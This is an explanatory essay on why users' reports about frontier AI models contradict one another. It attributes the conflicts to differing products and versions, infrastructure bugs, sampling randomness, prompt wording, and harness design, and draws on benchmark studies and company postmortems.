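# Why practitioners' anecdotes about frontier AI models contradict one another

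## What a report about an AI model leaves out

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Most are large language models, which are networks that companies train on vast amounts of text. They can write prose and code, answer questions and, with suitable software, work on a computer for hours at a stretch. Users' accounts of these models conflict to a degree that is odd for a mass-market product. One programmer reports that a model rebuilt a large program in an hour, while someone using a product with the same name reports that it could not answer a question any child would get right. An anecdote is an informal report like these, about what a model did for someone outside a planned test. Anecdotes and their own experience are nearly all the evidence most people have about what these models can do, so it matters whether the reports really conflict.

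In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla and a member of OpenAI's founding team, wrote a post about the conflict (quoted in Willison 2026). He wrote that OpenAI's free "Advanced Voice Mode", which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud, would "fumble the dumbest questions" while the company's top paid version of Codex would spend an hour coherently restructuring an entire codebase. Codex is a coding agent, a model with software that lets it read files, run programs and edit code on its own. Karpathy attributed the conflicting reports to two groups. People in the first had tried free ChatGPT a year earlier, or had watched viral clips of voice mode stumbling over whether to walk or drive to a car wash, and they laughed. The second group paid for the best agents, used them all day for programming, mathematics or research, and were staggered. He thought the groups were talking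 past each other, partly because only the second paid for the best agents and partly because the models had improved fastest in technical fields.

Willison added that voice mode, when asked for its knowledge cutoff (the date at which its training data end), gave April 2024. That suggests a model from the time of GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model that year. A model's answer about itself is weak evidence, but TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s voice mode just got a major upgrade* had already reported OpenAI's statement that voice sessions on paid plans began on GPT-4o and switched to the smaller GPT-4o mini once the allowance ran out. Text chats could use GPT-5.1 by then. The person in the viral clip and the engineer with Codex had used different models under one brand.

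Two people using the same model may be using different systems. The *model* is the trained network itself. Users interact with a *system*, which is the model together with its version, settings, tools, interface and harness. The harness is the software that feeds the model its inputs, keeps its memory and carries out its actions. Almost everyone who tells an anecdote about a system attributes what happened to the model alone.

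### What a complete report would contain

To know what an anecdote is evidence of, a reader would need the task, the product and its version, the settings, the prompt and any attached files, the number of tries, who judged the result and by what standard, and why the person chose to tell the story. Few posts include all of this, so two users who both write "ChatGPT failed" may be describing different tasks, versions or settings.

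| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Decide whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away | Move a payroll program of 40,000 lines to a new database |
| Product and version | Voice mode, free plan | Codex with GPT-6 Astra, Pro plan |
| Settings | Default | High reasoning effort |
| Prompt and files | One spoken sentence | Two pages of instructions and the whole codebase |
| Tries | One | Six, over two days |
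| Judge and standard | Ana, by common sense | The company's automatic tests, of which 3 out of 900 failed |
| Reason for telling | A funny clip | A warning to colleagues before a release |

Ana's system got an easy question wrong. Ben's did nearly all of a job in two days that might have taken a team some weeks, and another engineer might have called that a triumph. Their posts use the same words for very different results, so it is a mistake to count them as two pieces of evidence that "ChatGPT is bad". Matching reports of success can be just as misleading. Suppose Ana had asked for a soup recipe, cooked it and liked it, while Ben had asked for a contract clause that read well but that no lawyer ever looked at. Both would write "ChatGPT succeeded", although only Ana would have tested what it gave her.

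Two reports contradict each other only if they cannot both be true, which requires them to describe the same task and inputs, the same system, the same standard of success, and a comparable number of tries. A person's reason for reporting doesn't change what happened, but it does affect which tries others hear about, so two people with identical experiences can leave opposite impressions. When readers check these details, much of the online argument over whether a model "works" turns out to involve no disagreement about the facts.

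### Existence claims and rate claims

Reports can still seem to contradict each other when all their details match, because people use much the same words for two kinds of claim. An *existence claim* is that a system can do something at least once, such as "It solved my problem." A *rate claim* is about how often a system does something under stated conditions, such as "It usually fails at this."

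A system can be able to do a task and still usually fail at it. Both are true whenever its success rate over repeated tries, under fixed conditions, is above zero but below one half. If the rate is 20%, the system fails four times out of five, yet if a thousand people each try once, about two hundred will have a success to describe.

The two kinds of claim also need different evidence. One properly verified success settles an existence claim, and later failures can't undo it. A rate claim needs many tries under stated conditions. Without those conditions, "usually" describes an average over whatever tasks the speaker happens to have, so two truthful people with different jobs will report different averages.

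The word "cannot" causes the most confusion. "It cannot answer a simple question" means that no attempt would succeed, yet people often base this claim on one failed try. Even thirty failures in a row would not establish it, because a system that succeeds 10% of the time would still produce such a run about 4% of the time. Readers can also easily take "it can restructure a codebase" to mean "it will restructure yours". Karpathy's sentence has a mild form of this problem, since it describes both the fumbling and the hour of good work as things the products do, without giving a rate for either. The car-wash clips and the codebase stories show that failures and successes both occur, but not how often.

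The kind of claim people need depends on how they will use it. A firm that wants a model to process its invoices needs to know how often the model gets them right, and that rate must be high. Someone who worries that a model could break into a hospital's network may need to know only that a model has done it once.

### One name, several systems

Many users who leave the product and its version out of a report could not supply them if they tried. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a help page current in December 2026, users on the free plan and the low-priced Go plan get GPT-5.6 Luna, the fastest and cheapest model in its family, even when they press the "Think" button for a harder question. Plus subscribers can choose medium or high thinking with GPT-6 Sol. Pro subscribers can go one level higher or switch to GPT-6 Pro, which runs on a different model, GPT-6 Astra.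 An update, GPT-6.2, is replacing GPT-6 at several of these levels as it reaches people's accounts. These options apply only to the ChatGPT chat window, and Codex has its own list of models.

OpenAI's pages disagree about which model free users get. The 7 October entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) lists GPT-6 Luna, which is a generation newer than the model on the help page. OpenAI may have changed the rollout or failed to update one of the pages. A free user who relies on these pages may therefore report the wrong version.

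A report may also leave out reasoning effort, the amount of work a model does on a problem before it replies. More effort generally gives better but slower answers, and companies adjust it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that on 10 January the company shortened the Standard and Light thinking times of GPT-5.2 Thinking, because it had seen that users preferred faster replies, and lowered the Extended setting by mistake. It restored Extended on 4 February. For those 25 days, people who chose Extended got less thinking than the same setting had given them in December. Two users who correctly reported using "GPT-5.2 Thinking, Extended", one in December and one in late January, would have been describing different systems.

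Software can also choose the model without the user's input. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, the product switched automatically between quick and slower models. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reported that on 11 December the company removed automatic switching to the reasoning model for free and Go users, whose questions then went to GPT-5.2 Instant by default. The same hard question from the same free account could have reached a stronger model the week before that change than the week after. Paying customers can also be switched when they reach their usage limits. From March 2026, those who used up their allowance of GPT-5.4 Thinking were moved to GPT-5.4 mini, which was not listed in the model menu. Today, anyone on the $200 plan who uses up the weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro is moved automatically to GPT-5.6 at medium effort. The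 model can also change partway through a conversation. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 in March 2026, open chats continued with its successors.

Anecdotes, including Karpathy's, go out of date quickly for the same reasons. In July 2026, three months after his post, OpenAI replaced the old voice mode. *Introducing GPT‑Live* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a new voice model that hands harder questions to a frontier model in the background and then speaks the result. Free users got a smaller version. By September, voice users could draw on GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, depending on their plan (OpenAI, 2026). Someone who retells the car-wash story in December 2026 as a fact about ChatGPT's voice mode is describing a product that is no longer the default.

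### Complaints that a model has become worse

Every few months, many users report that a model has declined. These reports can be right, although companies' first checks have sometimes seemed to suggest that only the users' mood had changed. On at least two occasions, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, investigated and confirmed that users had noticed a real problem.

In August and early September 2025, people complained of erratic answers from Claude. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), published on 17 September, blamed three separate bugs in the infrastructure that serves the models. The longest ran from 5 August to 4 September and worsened from 29 August, according to the status notice that Willison (2025) quoted. It initially sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16%, a figure also reported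 in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

Those percentages are shares of requests, and a user makes many requests. If the fault had hit requests at random, someone who sent ten would have had about an 8% chance of encountering it in the early weeks and an 82% chance in the worst hour. If follow-up messages tended to return to the same server, fewer people would have encountered the fault, but those who did would have encountered it more often. Anthropic put the misrouted share below 0.0004% for customers who reached Claude through Google's cloud service. One of them could therefore truthfully report no change in the same week that a customer of Anthropic's own service reported, just as truthfully, that Claude had become much worse.

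Many people who complained suspected that Anthropic was quietly weakening the model to save money. Anthropic denied this, saying it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Outsiders cannot inspect the traffic, so they have only the company's word for both the denial and the percentages. The admission deserves more trust than the denial because it was embarrassing to make.

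The complaints of March and April 2026 concerned Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and this time the cause lay in the product around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which appeared on 23 April, gives three causes:

- On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long thinking had made the program seem frozen. It reversed this on 7 April. In between it had added several reminders that users could change the setting, and most stayed on the default.
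- On 26 March it shipped a change that was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so that Claude went on working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users saw forgetfulness and repetition. The fix came on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep text between actions to 25 words and final replies to 100 unless the task needed more. Coding quality suffered, and the company withdrew the line on 20 April.

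None of the three changes altered the model's weights, and none affected people who used the models directly through Anthropic's API. Anthropic did not say what share of requests was affected. Because each change affected different users on different dates, together they looked like a vague, general decline that some people noticed and others did not. Anthropic's own staff did not reproduce it at first, partly because some of them were using a different build from customers. The instruction that set a word limit had also passed the company's tests. Its effect appeared only in a broader set of evaluations run after the complaints, one of which showed a 3% drop in scores. Programmers readily blame the model for faults in the software around it, and *Don't Blame the LLM* (Vaughan, 2026) describes this habit among Codex users.

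Users' complaints about a model may have a real cause even when the company investigates and finds little. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), published for OpenAI's Codex team on 31 October, reported no conclusive large problem behind complaints of decline, only smaller faults and gradual shifts in behavior. In January 2026 a user, johnzfitch, traced one more fault to a security step that ran as the program started (*Ghost in the Codex Machine*). The fault had been in the released version since 1 October, so it was there throughout the team's investigation. This is one user's account, and it doesn't establish that the fault explains most of the complaints, but a fix followed within a day or so of the user's report.

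Complaints can also arise by chance, when neither the model nor anything around it has changed. Suppose a million users each give a system ten tasks a week, and each task has an 80% chance of success. In any given week, about 33,000 users will see at least half of their tasks fail. Some will post about it. Most will then have a normal week, which few people post about.

Users change too. Someone whose first small requests go well moves on to bigger ones, and a program that had a few hundred lines in the first week may have twenty thousand by the sixth, so the same model now has a much harder job. The Codex team's "shifts in behavior" probably include some of this, since Tibo linked part of the shift to new features such as compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that work can continue past the model's normal limit. Expectations presumably rise as well, so that a result that amazed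 someone in February is the least they will accept in May. People who read a thread about a model's decline can also blame that decline for failures they would otherwise have shrugged off.

A complaint caused by a bug looks the same from the outside as one with no real problem behind it. Anthropic wrote that in March 2026 it had trouble distinguishing early reports from normal variation in user feedback. It later thanked users for making the fixes possible by submitting cases through the program's feedback command or posting specific examples online that its engineers could reproduce.

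## Chance and the wording of the prompt

A language model's output is partly random, so when two people give the same system the same task in the same words, one may succeed and the other fail, even if no bug or update has changed the system.

A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software that runs it usually picks one by a weighted random draw, called sampling. Each new token becomes part of the input for the next one, so a different word early in a reply can lead to a different plan and a different result. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely tokens. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token, which removes most of the randomness. Some remains because chips round their numbers and may add them in a different order from one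 run to the next, which can change which of two almost equally likely tokens ranks first.

Small chances of error add up over a long task. A model that gets each of 100 steps right 99.3% of the time, and never repairs a mistake, completes about half of its runs without an error. Coding agents catch many of their own mistakes, so they fail less often than this calculation implies. Still, a model that rarely errs at any one step can fail on a long task for half of the people who use it.

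### How often two users will disagree

Suppose a system's success probability on a task is *p*, and Ana and Ben each try the task once. The chance that Ana succeeds and Ben fails is *p*(1 − *p*), and the chance of the reverse is the same, so their results differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is largest at *p* = 0.5, where it equals one half.

| Success probability | Two users get different results | Ten users do not all get the same result |
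|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 99.8% |
| 80% | 32% | 89% |
| 90% | 18% | 65% |
| 99% | 2% | 10% |

Even if a system succeeds nine times out of ten, a group of ten users who each try it once will usually disagree about whether it works, because at least one will see it fail. More tries per user reduce the disagreement, but slowly. If the success rate is 50% and everyone tries ten times, about one user in 18 will see two successes or fewer, and just as many will see eight or more. These two groups would make opposite claims about how often the same system succeeds, each based on ten tries.

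### The tasks on which users disagree most

Chance alone causes the most disagreement on tasks that a model completes about half the time. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures how long those tasks are. Its staff estimate how long a human expert takes to do each task in a collection, mostly software work, and then have a model attempt them all. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, each model made about eight attempts at each task. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the staff then fit an S-shaped (logistic) curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

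In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The tasks on which about half of users succeed have therefore grown from an hour of expert work to more than three working days, and an argument from early 2025 about whether models can manage a one-hour task is mostly out of date.

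The coin-flip description needs correcting because the horizon is an average over many tasks of similar length, some of which are much easier for a model than others. If the model's success probability across tasks of a given length has mean *m* and variance *v*, two people who try the *same* task get different results with probability 2*m*(1 − *m*) − 2*v*. Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time on half of the 27-hour tasks and 10% of the time on the rest, for an average of 50%. Two people who try the same task will get different results only 18% of the time. Two people who try different tasks, picked at random, will still get different results half the time, and both may think they have learned how the model handles three-day jobs in general.

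The horizons are rough estimates. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours when it came out in early 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, attributed the uncertainty to a shortage of very long tasks and a test collection that the best models had nearly exhausted. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people's speeds would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

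Horizons on ordinary work may be much shorter. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared data on research tasks inside OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons inferred from benchmark scores for matching models. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison mixes different tasks and different ways of counting success, so the exact ratios are unreliable. But a user whose work is messier than METR's tasks should expect a model to fail about half the time on jobs well short of 27 hours.

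People sometimes take a model's time horizon to mean that it can take over any shorter task. METR (2026) warned against this in January, noting that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. Even at 98%, two users who each tried the same task once would get different results about 4% of the time.

### Wording, chance and missing information

Two colleagues can get opposite answers from ChatGPT to essentially the same question. One asks whether they can make a model reason for longer through OpenAI's API, the interface that lets other programs use the company's models, and is told no. The other asks from a separate account and is told yes, through a newer part of the interface called the Responses API.

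Chance could explain this, since either colleague might have received the other answer on a second try. The wording could also explain it, because "essentially the same" is not the same. Or the question may have lacked something. OpenAI has offered both reasoning models, whose effort a programmer can set, and models such as GPT-4.1, which have no such setting. If neither colleague said which model they meant, each reply could be correct for some model. (Their accounts may also have held different memories and custom instructions, which would make them different systems.)

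*Prompt sensitivity* is the change in a model's results when someone rewords or reformats a request without changing its meaning. Adding the name of the model to a request changes its meaning, so any improvement that follows is not prompt sensitivity. A person given only the vaguer request would also have had to guess what was meant.

Telling the effect of wording apart from chance requires repeated runs. Suppose one wording succeeds half the time and another 70% of the time. A tester who wanted a four-in-five chance of detecting that difference would need about 90 runs of each. Few users do this. People usually try one wording, see it fail, try another, see it work, and credit the second wording. But in this example, sending the first prompt again would also have worked half the time.

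When two wordings have different success probabilities, *p* and *q*, and two users each try one, the probability that one succeeds and the other fails is *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). With 90% and 20%, that is 74%. Chance alone can never raise this probability above one half, so if two colleagues compare their results on many tasks and the results differ most of the time, something other than chance is contributing to the difference.

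### How much wording matters

Early studies found very large effects. Sclar and colleagues changed only features such as separators, capital letters and spacing, and found accuracy gaps of up to 76 percentage points between equivalent formats on LLaMA-2-13B, an open model that Meta released in 2023. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, reviews this and later work, including a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for the larger Llama-2-70B-chat. People still quote the 76-point figure, although it comes from a model far weaker than the ones they now argue about.

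Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argued that much of the reported spread came from the way researchers scored the answers. Many tests use software that accepts an answer only in a set form, or that never reads the reply at all and compares the probabilities the model gives to the answer letters. A correct answer in unexpected words then counts as wrong. Hua and colleagues gave seven models six benchmarks, each with 12 templates, which are different ways of wording and laying out the instructions around the same questions. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's small Gemma-2 ran from 25% to 90% under rigid scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged whether each reply meant the right thing, the standard deviation fell to half a point. (The paper gives the remaining range as 17 points, which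 is impossible with so small a deviation over 12 templates. It is probably a slip for 1.7.)

*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) supports the same explanation with newer, larger open models (70 to 120 billion parameters). Rewording only the correct option in multiple-choice questions raised the models' scores by 5 to 9 points, although they knew no more than before. These scoring problems don't affect a user who reads the reply, so the most dramatic figures in the literature are weak evidence of what users experience.

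The results of Hua and colleagues also suggest that wording matters to individual users. They had people grade the answers to a sample of 50 questions from each benchmark. For 73% of the questions, the verdict was the same under all 12 templates. For the rest, some templates produced a right answer and others a wrong one. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, this happened for 48% of questions. Hua and colleagues took the overall agreement as a sign of stability, and it is one for average scores. But a person with an anecdote has usually asked only one question, so the disagreements matter more to them than the steady average.

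In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on four sets of factual and mathematical questions. They reworded each question several ways, discarded any version that failed an automatic check for equal meaning, and switched off random sampling. Average accuracy usually moved by 5 points or less, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. But for as many as 23% of the questions, depending on the model and the test, the model got the original wording right and most of the rewordings wrong, or the reverse.

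GPT-4.1, the most capable general model they tested, did better, but its verdicts still differed in this way on 14% of the questions in SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, and on 3% of those in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Among the Qwen 3 models, larger size and long reasoning both made answers more consistent, so today's frontier models probably flip less often on questions like these.

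Turning off sampling doesn't fully separate the effect of wording from chance. If a model is almost equally likely to give a right or a wrong answer, any change to the input can switch the answer, even one that carries no information. Some of what these studies count as sensitivity to wording is probably the same uncertainty that would appear as run-to-run variation with sampling on. This would fit the finding that GPT-4.1's answers flipped most on obscure facts, where a model is often guessing.

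Some effects of format are harder to attribute to uncertainty. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separated the worked examples in a prompt. They tried 30 characters on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. Scores varied by 18 to 29 points on three small open models and by 46 points on GPT-4o, which scored 79% with an "@" and 33% with a "?". The question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance in GPT-4o's scores. Few people who chat with a model put worked examples before their question, and automatic scoring may have exaggerated some of the drops. Even so, the larger Llama model tested was no steadier than the smaller one.

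Format also affects recent models when the input is very long. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two Qwen models an invented encyclopedia in four formats: headed lists, plain lines, prose and tables. Up to roughly 64,000 tokens, about the length of a short novel, the models found nearly every fact in any format. At 128,000 tokens, one model's accuracy differed by 48 points between its best and worst formats. No format was best throughout, and one that worked well for one model or length could be the worst for another.

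Few studies have tested how wording affects the models people argue about in late 2026. *AlienBench* (2026), which found the clearest effect, asked ten models to describe a creature from another planet and counted how many of ten features differed from those of life on Earth. It worded the request in six ways and collected at least ten responses to each. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged between 3.8 and 6.6 out of 10 depending on the wording, and GPT-6 Astra between 2.1 and 5.1. With as few as ten responses per wording, some of this variation could be noise, but noise can't explain all of it, because one rewording raised the average of all ten models above their score on the original prompt.

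That rewording asked for "an organism" on "a planet other than Earth", where the original had "a creature" on "an alien planet". An organism might be a plant or a microbe, while most people would take a creature to be an animal. The effect may therefore come partly from a change in meaning, and the models may have been right to respond to it. The task also asks for something invented, so it has no correct answer.

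By contrast, *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found no statistically reliable shift in four models' choices when questions about what to deal with first in a given situation were reworded. A model wrote the new versions, and the researchers kept the 262 that two other models accepted as equivalent. They warn that this doesn't cover every possible rewording. A recent publication date doesn't mean that a study tested recent models. Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, warns that small changes of phrasing can alter clinical advice, but tested models such as GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and BioBERT, which are several generations old.

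With today's frontier models, harmless rewording of a prompt probably changes the average result very little and sometimes reverses a particular one, most often when the model was close to guessing. Nobody has published a test of this on multi-day coding jobs with the best agents, where the most heated anecdotes come from.

### Why wording might matter

A model turns a prompt into long lists of numbers, its internal representation, and reworks them through a series of layers before it predicts a token. One might expect two prompts with the same meaning to end up close together. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, found that they move apart instead. They used a standard approximation from calculus to limit how much the log probability of the right answer can differ between two prompts:

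|difference in log probability| ≤ (steepness) × (distance between the representations)

Steepness means how quickly the log probability changes as the representation changes. In Llama 3.2-3B, the distance between the two representations grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones, so the limit stayed loose. A loose limit allows a large difference but doesn't cause one, so Liu and Chu also made the two representations identical at a chosen layer, and sensitivity fell. This is better evidence, although making two internal states identical would tend to make the outputs more alike whatever had made them differ. The models had at most 4 billion parameters, and nobody knows whether frontier models behave the same way.

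Other proposals concern attention and training. Su and colleagues found that effective separators led the model to give more weight to the important words in the examples. Sadrieh studied the usual remedy for prompt sensitivity, which is to train a model on several phrasings of each instruction. For 57% of the model's parameters, at least two phrasings required changes in opposite directions, and averaging those changes wasted about a fifth of the correction. Training on many phrasings therefore helps less than one would hope.

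Sadrieh also found that 54% of the variation in results on individual examples came from how well a phrasing suited the example. A phrasing that helped with one example often hurt with another, and almost none was best on every example. This weakens the case for lists of recommended phrases, and it may explain why a colleague's favorite prompt so often disappoints.

### What skilled users do differently

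Experienced users get better results mainly by giving the model more context, such as the relevant files, the version of a program they use, and what they have already tried. The colleague who asked about the API could have named the model and told ChatGPT to check the current documentation, since interfaces change after a model's training data end. Even a minor detail can help a weak model. When Su and colleagues added a sentence identifying the separator the prompt used, Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score rose by 14 points.

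Prompts also differ in whether they define success. "Clean up this module" leaves the model to decide when to stop, and the user may judge the result by a standard the prompt didn't include. "Remove the duplicated code, keep every public function name, and make sure all 900 tests still pass" gives the model and the user the same standard.

A model that can check its own work by running the tests, opening the page it has built or recalculating a total can try again when it fails. If each attempt independently works half the time and the check catches every failure, the success rate is 75% after two attempts and 88% after three. Real gains are smaller, because a model that has misread a task tends to misread it again and tests miss some errors.

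A user who adds a rule to the prompt after every disappointing reply may be lowering the odds of a flawless one. Eliav gave the five models between 10 and 160 simple rules to follow at once, such as word limits and forbidden words. By 80 rules, no model produced a single perfect response in any format. Much of this is because small failure rates compound. A model that obeyed each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, would obey all 80 less than 2% of the time.

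Prompting techniques need checking too. Faghih and colleagues had models restate a question in several ways before answering it, and reported more correct answers from six of seven models. GPT-4.1's share of correct answers on SimpleQA rose from 39% to 42%. But the technique mostly led GPT-3.5 to guess when it would otherwise have declined to answer, so its correct answers rose by 3 points while its wrong answers jumped from 40% to 68%.

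These habits widen the gap between users' results, because success rates depend on the user as well as the model. If a careful user succeeds 90% of the time on a kind of task and a hasty one 40% of the time, their results will differ in 58% of paired tries.

### "You prompted it wrong"

People who do well with a model often blame the prompts of those who don't, and sometimes they are right. In tests by Faghih and colleagues, some models answered up to 30% more of the questions correctly under at least one wording than under the original, although trying several wordings also gives a model more chances to get the right answer.

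The reply doesn't explain every failure. The server bug that misrouted Claude requests in August 2025 had nothing to do with anyone's prompt. At *p* = 0.8, the same prompt fails about one try in five by chance. And in Eliav's test with 80 rules, neither changing the format nor moving the rules to another part of the prompt solved the problem for any of the five models.

A critic who wants to show that the prompt was at fault can supply a better one. Both people then run both prompts on the same system, enough times to rule out luck, and compare the success rates. The new prompt must not contain the solution. For example, if the critic uses it to point out which line of a program has a bug, the critic has done the hard part. It also matters whether the critic could have written the prompt without knowing the answer, because the original user won't know the answer to the next problem.

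Someone who blames a failure on the prompt without offering a better one is claiming only that *some* other wording would have worked. No number of failures can refute this, because there is always another wording to try. The claim becomes completely untestable when the only evidence of a bad prompt is that the model failed. A skeptic can dismiss successes in the same way, by attributing any good result to luck and never saying how many in a row would be too many to be luck.

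## Input format and the software around the model

Two users can send the same prompt to the same model and still give it different inputs. Their software may present the task in a different form, keep different parts of the earlier conversation, or offer different tools. On one set of puzzle games, changes like these raised one model's score from 13% to 99%.

### What a harness does on each turn

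A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next. Anything it can use from earlier in a task has to be in the input that the harness sends, and the harness assembles that input afresh on every turn. When a model plays a game, a turn goes roughly like this:

1. The harness reads the current state of the game and converts it into a form the model accepts, such as a grid of numbers, a written description or a screenshot.
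2. It adds the instructions and a record of earlier turns. That record may hold the model's past actions, its notes and the private reasoning it produced before each reply, or only some of these.
3. If the whole input is too long, the harness shortens it. It can delete the oldest turns (truncation) or have the model replace them with a summary (compaction).
4. The model reasons and replies with an action, sometimes with notes for later.
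5. The harness finds the action in the reply, carries it out and starts again with the new state.

Coding agents work the same way, with files and test results in place of the game. Any step can go wrong. The model may misread a screenshot, or the harness may delete a turn the task depended on, but the user sees only that the task failed.

In practice, the harness affects the model's reasoning, because it determines which of the model's earlier conclusions remain available to it. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a cleaner division, in which the harness leaves all the reasoning to the model.

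### How two settings tripled a score

The best-documented case is ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 puzzle games from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. Each game shows a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colors. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, and nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that at least two untrained people solved each game, while every frontier model scored below 1% in March 2026.

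The score measures how efficiently a model completes levels, so it isn't a success rate. For each level a model completes, ARC Prize divides the number of actions a human needed by the number the model needed and squares the result. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human gets a quarter of the credit, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more.

The official harness sent each grid as text. It kept the model's visible replies but threw away its private reasoning after every action, and it deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

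At first, ARC Prize blamed the models' low scores on their reasoning. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, its staff used coding agents to review 160 replays by the two models, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%, and then checked the findings by hand. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 had found by its sixth step that one key turned a bucket and another poured paint, but it never combined the two to copy the target pattern. ARC Prize concluded that the models noticed local effects but failed to build them into a theory of the game.

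That analysis prompted OpenAI's engineers to examine their own model's attempts. They saw the same confusion and traced much of it to the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the harness retained the model's reasoning and used compaction. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%.

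OpenAI trains its models to think in private messages before they reply, and ChatGPT and Codex keep those messages in the conversation. The official harness discarded them. If the model worked out that a key swaps two colors and planned its next five moves, on the next turn it would see only a record of its last move and perhaps a brief note, and would have to interpret the game again from scratch. With its reasoning retained, the model thought for less time before each action and followed more coherent strategies. This helps explain how the score tripled while the model produced only a sixth as many output tokens.

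Compaction mattered because the games are long. One text grid takes a little over 4,000 characters, so 175,000 characters hold about 40 grids, and the animation after a single move can take up several of them. By the later levels, the turn that showed what a key does may be gone, but a summary can preserve that rule in one line.

### When a lost fact matters

OpenAI published only the combined effect of the two settings. Lencevicius (2026), in *When the harness decides success*, tried to separate them with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four of the games. The model averaged 9 points out of 100 with the official harness, and 63 when the harness summarized old turns instead of deleting them. With summaries but no invitation to write notes, it averaged 36. Adding the model's earlier reasoning to that setup raised the average to 72. Notes and retained reasoning may therefore partly substitute for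 each other.

These figures are uncertain, as Lencevicius acknowledges. Each average rests on one run per game, and two runs of one game under the official harness scored 58 and 18. The choice of harness was also already known to make a large difference in these four games. The gain from summaries is the best-supported result, since the score rose in all four games and reached 100 in two.

A simpler experiment by Lencevicius gave much clearer results. The harness showed a model a fact, deleted it from the history, and later asked for it in a question with ten options. When GPT-6 Luna could look the fact up again, it did so and answered correctly in all 200 episodes. When it couldn't, it was right 7.5% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed. Claude Haiku 5.5 also scored perfectly with the lookup, but got nothing right without it because it declined to choose an option. A user of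 GPT-6 Luna might complain that the model makes things up, and a user of Claude Haiku that it won't answer, although the harness had deleted the same fact in both cases.

Forgetting does the most damage when the lost information exists nowhere else. A coding agent that loses the contents of a file can open the file again, but it can't recover an instruction from an hour ago not to touch the billing code if nobody wrote it down. The Claude Code bug of March 2026 caused the second kind of loss, because Claude could still read the code but had lost its reasons for changing it. In ARC-AGI-3, a model can relearn a forgotten rule by pressing the key again, but each press lowers its score.

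### Text or image

*VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol the games as pictures instead of the text grids used in the official harness. This raised the score from 13.3% to 47.3%, a larger gain than OpenAI got from both of its memory settings.

A likely reason is that a text grid reaches the model as one long string, in which a cell and the cell directly below it are dozens of tokens apart. The model has to reconstruct every wall and shape from that string. Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the opening level of one game as a text grid and as an image. The model failed after 200 to 300 actions with the text grid but needed only 12 to 24 with the image, compared with about 10 for a human. Banwait calls this a single trial, despite reporting ranges, so it is only an illustration.

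Images also use fewer tokens. Han and colleagues put an image at about 308 tokens and the same grid as text at roughly 4,000, so part of the gain may have come from having room for more history. This would fit their finding that text grids did about as well as images in their finished harness, which has other ways of preserving history, although the text grids used more than twice as many tokens per game.

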